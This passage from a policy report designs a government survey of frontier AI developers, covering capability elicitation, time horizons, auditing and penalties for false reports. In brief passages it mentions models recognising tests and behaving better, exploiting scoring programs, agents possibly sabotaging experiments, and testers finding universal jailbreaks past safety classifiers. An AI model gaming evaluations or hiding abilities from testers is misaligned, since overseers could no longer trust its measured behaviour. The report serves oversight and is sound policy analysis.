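The same rise in automation can have very different effects on the pace of research. If AI did a share *s* of research work instantly, and nothing else held the work up, research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Going from 20% to 25% would raise the pace from 1.25 times to 1.33 times, while going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 times to 20 times. Shortages of chips would keep the real gains much smaller, but a five-point change on the form could still be trivial or alarming, depending on the starting level. Chan and colleagues note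 that research might be almost entirely automated and still move no faster because one task depends on people, and that automating that last task would barely change the figures.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit based on human understanding instead. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it until they could. Unlike the automation figures, this test has a clear consequence, but it leaves the auditor with the difficult job of deciding how much understanding is enough.

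An agency can set lower-stakes thresholds in the meantime. For example, it could require a developer to send a letter of explanation if the share of its research compute used by unapproved agent runs doubled within two quarters. If the agency set that threshold too low, the developer would only have to write an unnecessary letter.

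## Asking about what the models can do

Capability is harder to learn from a questionnaire than compute or internal use. A developer can look up in its job logs how many chip-hours its agents used last quarter, but it has to test a new model to learn whether the model could break into a power company's network. The score depends on the prompts, tools, computing time and number of tries the testers give the model, so two engineers can test the same model honestly and report very different results.

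### One model, several true scores

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do in a test, through prompting, tools, extra training and computing time. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The model fixed 72.7% with one attempt at each bug. Anthropic then let it make several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the software's existing tests, and had a second model pick the best of the rest. This raised the score to 80.2%, eliminating more than a quarter of the failures without any change to the model. If a survey had asked for "the model's score on SWE-bench Verified", Anthropic could truthfully have reported either number.

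Computing time can matter even more. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that models with extra time to reason can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings. The difference is greater for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. A model that scores below a danger threshold on hacking questions might still break into a system once it can run code, look up newly published security flaws and keep trying.

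The score also depends on how testers count repeated tries. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, its chance of at least one success in four independent tries is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and its chance of succeeding on all four is 0.5⁴, or 6%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 models answer 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but they averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants. One of the weaker models scored about 99% when one success was enough and about 19% when it had to be right every time.

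Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong, so the 85.8% figure doesn't measure how reliable these models are at ordinary work. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images, where extra reasoning time helped much less than on text.

Officials need a model's best score for some decisions and the score it reaches dependably for others. Someone attacking a computer network can usually try again, so a model that succeeds one time in four may be dangerous. A company that lets an agent manage its training runs overnight needs it to succeed every time. If firms report the number of attempts and successes on each task, officials can work out both scores.

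### What to demand with every score

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have collected the results of safety tests, but a result is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. The form should require these with every score:

| Condition | Example of a complete entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Internal name, date, refusals switched off | A version that declines dangerous requests scores near zero, whatever it could do |
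| Release status | Staff only since 3 February | Officials can't tell whether outsiders could repeat the test |
| Tools and prompts | Code execution, web search, the company's own agent software | A model without its usual tools looks harmless |
| Budget | 2 million tokens an attempt; 18% of attempts hit the limit | Running out of time looks like inability |
| Attempts | Six per task, with the successes on each | Best and dependable scores look alike |
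| Who ran the test | Contractor, paid by the company | Officials can't judge the tester's independence |
| Signs the model knew | Its reasoning mentioned a test in 7% of attempts; staff read a sample of 200 | Good behaviour may last only as long as the test |
| Cheating | 11 attempts exploited the scoring program; counted as failures | The score partly measures skill at fooling the marker |

Routine practice at METR, an AI evaluator, shows that this is feasible. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, which is kept separate so that the tuning doesn't inflate the score. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, and people review the runs that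 software or staff have flagged for possible cheating.

Test awareness is the hardest row to fill in. Charnock and colleagues include it among the results developers should disclose for internal models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, or hide an ability. Staff can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but Caparelli Piochi warns that this reasoning can differ from what determines the model's output. Finding no such remarks is therefore weak reassurance. A company could also run the same tasks in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, and report both scores. A large difference would be a warning even if the model never mentioned a test.

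### What a time horizon can report

An official who wants a single number will probably think of METR's time horizon. To produce it, METR has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a type of average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as each task's length. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*

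where *t* is the task's length in human time, *p* is the model's chance of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which *p* is one half, which works out at 2 to the power α/β. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

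A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix the curve, with β at about 0.56, and the curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. It would also put the 99% horizon at about half a minute, but that figure is too unreliable to use. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, almost all of them free of errors.

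On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task.

Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law imposed duties on models with a horizon above eight hours, either model could have been above or below the threshold. Part of the uncertainty comes from measuring how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid timings for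 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

The trend in time horizons is much more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human timings could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The one bias this analysis could not test, stronger people attempting the harder tasks, might change the doubling time. Time horizons are therefore better for warning that AI progress is speeding up than for deciding which model needs safeguards. Even then, the same proportional increase can be harder to achieve at longer horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

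Much of what a regulator cares about falls outside the measure. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect work such as generating research ideas and choosing between them. METR's November update added some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

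*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted another index into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, and each company's figure depends on which tasks its staff hand to agents. But the gap is far too large for a survey to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of the jobs that agents do inside a company.

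### Tests that wear out

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which is more capable. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because models had passed 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4% on the new exam, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

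Errors in the answer key make a benchmark less useful as scores rise. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84% on them. If a company reported 90%, its model might have learned the key's mistakes. The 99 were not a random sample of the exam, so the error rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

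METR also ran short of tasks hard enough to measure newer models. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number longer than eight hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that, to bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the old chart ended there. Horizons on that chart had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. More than six months after the warning, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

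At that rate, a set of tasks with room for a fourfold increase stays useful for about eight months. Clearance for a federal form can remain valid for three years, long enough for nine doublings, or roughly a 500-fold increase. A form that named its benchmarks in the main text would collect useless scores for most of that period.

The agency should put the tests in an annex and ask for approval of the procedure for replacing them along with the form. It could retire a test once two developers pass 90%, say, and introduce the replacement a quarter or two earlier so that the two series overlap. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, on public benchmarks that the developers consider relevant to automating AI research. They concede that the two benchmarks they name, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro,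 may be close to saturation. The timetable suits a survey, but the agency should choose the tests, or each company will pick those on which its models score well.

The form can't simply add METR's time horizon to the list, because METR keeps some of its tasks private. Companies that ran the test themselves would see those tasks and could train on them, deliberately or accidentally. The form can instead ask for any time horizon that an outside evaluator has measured.

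### Who runs the test

Developers get the first results, often long before release. Anthropic, for example, published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it. Developers' staff also know the model best and can retrain it for a test. But developers choose the test, the budget and the date, and they have a stake in the score.

Government institutes choose their own tests but depend on developers for access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works under the voluntary agreements described earlier, and the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 without a law obliging developers to hand over models. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways past them, including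 universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

Outside evaluators can publish their results, which makes them easier for others to examine. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access and tokens. METR takes at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon test and doesn't promise to cover every model. By the summer it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

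Published assessments can also leave out important evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A confidential survey doesn't need this compromise, so the form should require companies to attach unredacted copies of every outside assessment.

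The three sources will often report different results for the same model. Suppose the developer reports 30% on a hacking test, an outside evaluator 38% and a government institute 45%. If the developer allowed 1 million tokens an attempt, the evaluator 2 million and the institute 4 million, all three may be right. The institute can check by repeating the test at the developer's settings. If it also gets 30%, the developer reported its result accurately but allowed too few tokens to show what the model can do.

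### When an answer is enough

A government can't test every model for every ability, so the survey should help it decide what to test. If six developers each brought four new models into internal use in a quarter, testing for one kind of ability at one to two weeks per model would take 24 to 48 weeks of a team's time. That would keep two to four teams busy all quarter.

The government can rely on a developer's answer, without running its own test, when no plausible improvement in elicitation would change its decision. Suppose it requires extra safeguards once a model passes 50% on the hacking test, and its own testers have never beaten a developer's score by more than 15 points. It can accept a reported score of 20%, but it should test a model reported at 40%, because better elicitation could raise that score above 50%.

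Other entries on the form should also trigger one, whatever the score:

- many attempts hit the token limit
- the model often mentioned that it was in a test
- the score rose sharply since the last quarter
- the company skipped a test on the list
- the company has raised the model's computing budget since testing it

Caparelli Piochi's argument about stale evaluations explains the last entry. A test at a fixed budget doesn't show what a model can do with a bigger one. An official who looked only at new models would miss an old one that had become more capable because its owner let it think for longer.

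A trigger works only if the government can get access to the model, and the government has the least informal leverage over models that a developer never plans to release. A law that creates the survey should also let the agency test any model reported on the form, including those that only the developer's staff can use.

The testers would still need the form, because only the developer can tell them that an internal model exists, when staff started using it, and which tests it had passed or failed by then.

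### Weak tests, truthfully reported

A company that wants a low score can get one without lying. It can give the model one attempt, a small budget and poor tools, test a version that refuses dangerous requests, or assign the work to a junior engineer with two days to spare. Even if the company reported the result accurately, the score would be a poor measure of what the model could do for a determined user.

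The remedy is to set a minimum effort for the tests. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available to users and test for dangerous abilities at that budget, with logs to support the declaration. A survey can instead require the largest budget that anyone inside the company can use, which is often higher. It can also require the tools that the company's own agents use, a version of the model with refusals switched off, tuning on separate practice tasks, and six attempts at each task, as METR makes. The budget and tool requirements follow the company's own practice, so they will rise as models and tools improve, whereas a fixed number of tokens would soon be too small.

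The form should also ask for scores at a quarter, a half and all of the maximum budget. If a model gets 38%, 40% and 40%, more computing time probably won't help it much. If it gets 22%, 31% and 40%, the score is still climbing, and 40% is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The three runs together take less than twice the computing time of a single full-budget run, and a firm would find it hard to report a flat curve unless the score had really levelled off or the firm was committing fraud.

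If the rules set a minimum, companies may do no more than that, and no rule can force an engineer to think of a clever prompt. The largest budget a company offers may also be much smaller than the one available to a government that stole the model, or to anyone if the developer publishes the weights. Caparelli Piochi accepts that budget declarations work only where the provider controls the computers that run the model.

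The agency could estimate how much these weaknesses matter by picking one reported score at random each quarter and giving its own testers two weeks to beat it with any method they like. If the testers gained 5 points on average, officials could rely on most of the answers. If the testers gained 25, officials should raise the minimum and test many more models themselves.

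## Detecting and deterring false answers

Nobody outside government knows whether frontier developers have lied in compulsory reports, because the few reports they have filed are confidential. The best evidence on false answers comes from other industries, where firms had a reason to misreport and someone could compare their answers with another source.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid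 about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers and the state regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers picked the auditor by lottery and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The other factories kept hiring their own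 auditors.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not the choice of auditors. The factories with assigned auditors also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

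The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. They argue that each change needed the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still invent readings, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win customers. The changes also didn't reduce nonresponse. In the first year, 70% of factories with assigned auditors submitted a report, compared with 74% of the rest.

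The companies that agreed with the White House to hire safety auditors by 31 December will choose those auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories did. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on all developers, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of their work. Random assignment would help less here than in Gujarat, because there are only six developers and a handful of qualified auditors, so an auditor that upsets one company will soon have to work with it again.

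### Relabelled research and an unticked box

A firm can also mislead by moving costs between categories, without changing any total. After a tax reform in 2008, China cut the profits tax for firms whose research spending reached a set share of sales. For large firms, spending 3% of sales on research lowered the tax rate from 25% to 15%. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 26 million could report 4 million of office costs as research, reach the 30 million threshold and save 10 million in tax.

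Many Chinese firms seem to have relabelled other expenses as research in response to a tax cut. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of reported research spending. They used a model of how firms responded to the tax cut, because they had tax records but could not inspect each firm's accounts. The tax cut also increased real research, but the reported spending overstated the increase. An AI developer could relabel in the same way by logging a training job as customer service.

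A question on New York's layoff notices fails for a different reason. Since March 2025, employers filing advance notice of a mass layoff in the state have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" was a cause. Those that tick the box must name the technology, such as AI or robots, according to Entrepreneur. The latest published count seems to date from spring 2026, when the National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation.

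If automation had contributed to layoffs at even 2% of those companies, and every company had answered honestly, the chance that all 160 would leave the box blank would have been 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%. So either automation causes very few mass layoffs or some companies wrongly left the box blank. Nobody can tell which, because answering requires a judgement about causes and companies keep no record that would prove a blank box false. Companies also have a reason not to volunteer that they have replaced staff with software.

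### Opposite temptations

A developer would usually want a regulator to believe its models are less dangerous, its research less automated and its training runs smaller than they are. But it would want investors to believe progress is fast and AI is making its staff far more productive. Firms do exaggerate to investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

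A company may be tempted to understate its AI use to a regulator and overstate it to investors, so its reports to the two can be checked against each other. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by telling a regulator that agents do 20% of its research when the true figure is 60%. If it tells investors 60%, anyone who sees both numbers knows that one is false. If it tells investors 20% as well, it looks slower than its rivals and might raise $40 million less in its next share sale, which would reduce its gain from lying to $10 million.

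The check works only when both reports describe the same thing. A company could truthfully tell investors that AI "leads" most of its research and tell the government that agents launched 15% of research runs without approval. So the form should ask companies to attach any figures they gave investors that quarter on the same subjects and explain any differences. The check also fails when a company wants to hide the same fact from regulators and investors, as a developer would if its agents had sabotaged its experiments.

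Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had public and private versions that differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. In the private version, which METR was able to read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

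Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public statement matched the central estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out the uncertainty, which an official deciding whether to act would most have needed.

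A survey could prevent this by asking a company for its best estimate and the probability it assigns to having crossed the threshold. Such estimates are still hard to prove false. METR concluded from its own measurement in the autumn that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. An inspector could never show that a company that wrote 1.8 was wrong, but could show that its executives were reading memos at the time that put the figure at 2.5.

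### When lying pays

A company that cares only about money gains from lying if

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is what it gains from the lie, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *F* the penalty if they do. Suppose that understating a model's training compute lets a developer skip a round of government tests and earn $50 million by releasing sooner. With a 30% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million, before honesty pays better.

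Few of the laws that could apply come near that:

| Law | Maximum fine for a company | Largest gain it deters at a 30% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on false statements | $500,000, or twice the gain if that is larger | $150,000 |
| California (SB 53) | $1 million per violation | $300,000 |
| New York (RAISE Act), repeat violation | $3 million | $900,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $180 million, if turnover is $20 billion |

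A federal rule allows a fine of twice the gain, but this deters lying only when the chance of detection is above 50%, however large the gain. If a firm gains $50 million from a lie, the fine would be $100 million, and with a 30% chance of detection the expected fine is only $30 million. To deter the lie at 30%, the fine would have to be more than 3.3 times the gain.

A prosecutor could try to count each false line as a separate violation. A company that lied on every line of an 11-line quarterly form would file 44 false lines a year, and in California it might face $44 million in penalties. Even that would deter lying only for gains of up to about $13 million, and a court might treat the whole year as one violation.

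The penalty can be smaller if detection is more likely. At a 10% chance of detection it would have to exceed $500 million, and at 60% about $83 million. Requiring companies to keep records for longer also raises the chance of detection. If a company must keep its logs for a year, and officials have an independent 30% chance each quarter of noticing a false entry, the chance that they notice it within the year is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The penalty would then have to exceed only about $66 million.

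Wrongful accusations weaken deterrence, because an honest company that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by lying. If officials penalise 30% of companies that lie but also 5% of honest ones, lying raises the risk of a penalty by only 25 percentage points, and the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter a lie that would gain the company $50 million. An agency that raises fines without improving its checks can make this problem worse.

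A company caught lying can lose more than the fine. If a proven lie delayed its next model by a month, and a month's sales were worth $200 million, a 30% chance of the delay would have an expected cost of $60 million, enough to deter the lie without any fine. The federal government could probably impose such a delay on a public release today through its informal review of new models. The company might also lose government contracts, or staff who joined because they trusted its safety promises. These losses are hard to predict and depend on current politics, so they are a poor reason to leave the statutory fine at $1 million. A fine set as a share of turnover, as in Europe, grows with the company and with what it could gain by lying.

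### How many log entries to check

The chance of detection depends largely on how many records someone inspects. If a share *f* of the entries in a developer's job log is false, and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 2% are false, checking 149 entries gives a 95% chance. The size of the log hardly matters, so 149 is enough whether the company ran ten thousand jobs that quarter or ten million. Smaller lies need much larger samples:

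| Share of entries that are false | Entries to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an inspector takes two hours to read a job's code and settings and talk to whoever launched it, checking 149 entries takes about 300 hours, or a month's work for two people. An agency with a dozen qualified inspectors could do this for six developers every quarter.

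This calculation assumes that an inspector recognises every false entry. An inspector who spots only half of them needs to check 299 entries instead of 149 for the same 95% chance of catching one. The agency can measure the detection rate by adding mislabelled jobs to the sample, without telling the inspectors which ones, and counting how many they catch. Rechecking a fifth of each inspector's entries, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would show which inspectors were careless or too friendly with firms.

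Picking entries with equal probability also works poorly for catching lies about a few large jobs. Suppose a log has 100,000 entries and a single mislabelled training run accounts for 20% of the chip-hours. A random sample of 149 entries would include that run about once in 670 tries. If the inspector instead picks entries in proportion to their chip-hours, each pick has a 20% chance of landing on the run, and 14 picks have a 96% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore take most of their sample by chip-hours and a smaller part by entry, to catch lies about the many small jobs that agents launch.

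No sample can find a job that the company left out of the log.

### Sources outside the developer's control

To find missing jobs, officials need records that the developer didn't write:

| Source | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | Chips the company owns but left off the form | Rented chips, chips bought through resellers, and what any chip was doing |
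| Electricity meters | A data centre that used far more power than the reported chip-hours need | Which jobs ran there |
| Cloud companies' invoices | Rented chips missing from the form | Chips an affiliate paid for |
| Payroll | Claims of human review that too few people work there to have done | Contractors, and how carefully anyone looked |
| Securities filings | Spending or claims of progress that don't fit the form | Developers that don't sell shares to the public |
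| Whistleblowers | Mislabelled jobs and orders to hide things | Whatever nobody noticed or dared to report |

An inspector can check reported chip-hours against electricity use. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at full load for a 90-day quarter, would use about 300 gigawatt-hours and supply 216 million chip-hours. If the meter shows 300 gigawatt-hours and the developer reported 108 million chip-hours, about half the power is unexplained. Idle chips draw some power too, so the inspector would ask how many were idle. The federal government doesn't yet collect these readings nationwide, so the agency would have to get them from the utility.

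The agency running the survey can check claims about oversight against payroll. Suppose a company reports that experts spent half an hour reviewing each of 100,000 code changes in one quarter. That is 50,000 hours of work. A full-time employee works about 500 hours a quarter, so the reviews would take 100 people who did nothing else. If the payroll shows only 40 engineers qualified to do them, the claim is false.

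Meters, invoices and sales records only check totals, so they would miss the kind of relabelling that Chinese firms did. A job uses about the same electricity whether it is logged as research or customer service. Minute-by-minute readings may hint at a large training run, because its chips tend to pause and resume together, but that wouldn't be enough evidence for an official to prosecute. An official can show that a label is wrong only by using the log itself and asking people who know what the job was for.

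A relabelling scheme usually needs several people, any of whom might report it. If 12 people know about it and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31%. That is about the detection rate in the $50 million example, even without inspecting any logs. The agency can raise this chance by protecting and paying informants. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. On a $167 million penalty, that would be at least $16.7 million, enough to compensate an engineer for never working in the industry again. Rewards also attract false tips, which inspectors can check against the log.

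A firm is least likely to have an informant when few people there understand what happened. If AI agents launch and label the firm's computing jobs, there may be nobody who knows that a label is wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn, two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic's arrangement is the more generous. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information on compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Sizov (2026) describes the terms for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't veto what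 they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's assessment of research acceleration, published three weeks later, gives an idea of what such access can and can't establish. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms describe, perhaps because the work had started in August. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence Anthropic removed included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

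More access seems to have brought more redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under weaker terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the METR reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so the company had much less to protect.

Midway through the autumn assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, the part closest to what a compulsory survey would ask. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs permission to come back has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor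 that needed to be rehired. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the promise. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each evaluator has a set task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing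 how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, is to put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish claims based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

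Apollo has already used that right. By 4 December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

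Evaluators on site understand a company's systems far better than a visiting inspector would, and they make some lies much riskier. But the company decides where they may look and can withdraw that access later. A survey law should have the regulator collect the evaluators' unredacted reports and require the company to explain any check it cancels. The regulator could use what employees said without the company's attestation, since section 705 of the Defense Production Act already allows it to take sworn testimony.

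### Signatures and honest corrections

A named executive should sign each return. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States have had to certify its financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. The executive would keep only a small part of what the company gained from a lie but would serve the whole sentence, so a personal penalty can deter lying even when the company might treat a fine as a business expense. The penalty fails if the executive arranges not to know that an answer is false. To prevent that, each line of the form should name the person who prepared it and the record it came from, so that an investigator can trace a false figure to whoever changed it.

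Penalties this large can discourage a company from correcting an honest mistake in an old return. If the company would pay the full penalty for admitting the mistake, but has only a 30% chance of paying it for keeping quiet, it will keep quiet. Admitting an error must therefore cost less than the expected cost of hiding it, and the simplest way to ensure this is to charge nothing. Similarly, under American tax law, a taxpayer who files a corrected return before the tax authority contacts them about an audit generally escapes the penalty for inaccuracy. A survey could excuse any error that the company reports within 30 days of finding it, if no inspector has already asked about it.

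Public corrections can be useful. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it had not adequately supported a claim based partly on a staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. METR also published both its original and updated reviews, with an account of how they differed. The agency should likewise keep every version of a return, so that officials can see what the company believed and when.

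A company could abuse the protection by understating its training compute in January, releasing the model untested in March and claiming to discover the error in June. A company whose error is excused should therefore still have to meet the duties the error let it avoid. If the correct figure would have required tests, the company should have to hold back its next release until the government has tested the model already on the market. This would remove the incentive to lie, even when nobody can prove that the company did.

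The direction of a company's errors is also evidence of whether they are honest, because honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth about equally often. If a developer corrects eight figures in two years and all eight had made it look less automated or less dangerous than it was, the chance of that happening by accident is 1 in 256. An inspector should then check the developer's next log much more closely and choose most of the sample from the lines that it keeps getting wrong in its own favour.

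## Protecting the answers and publishing results

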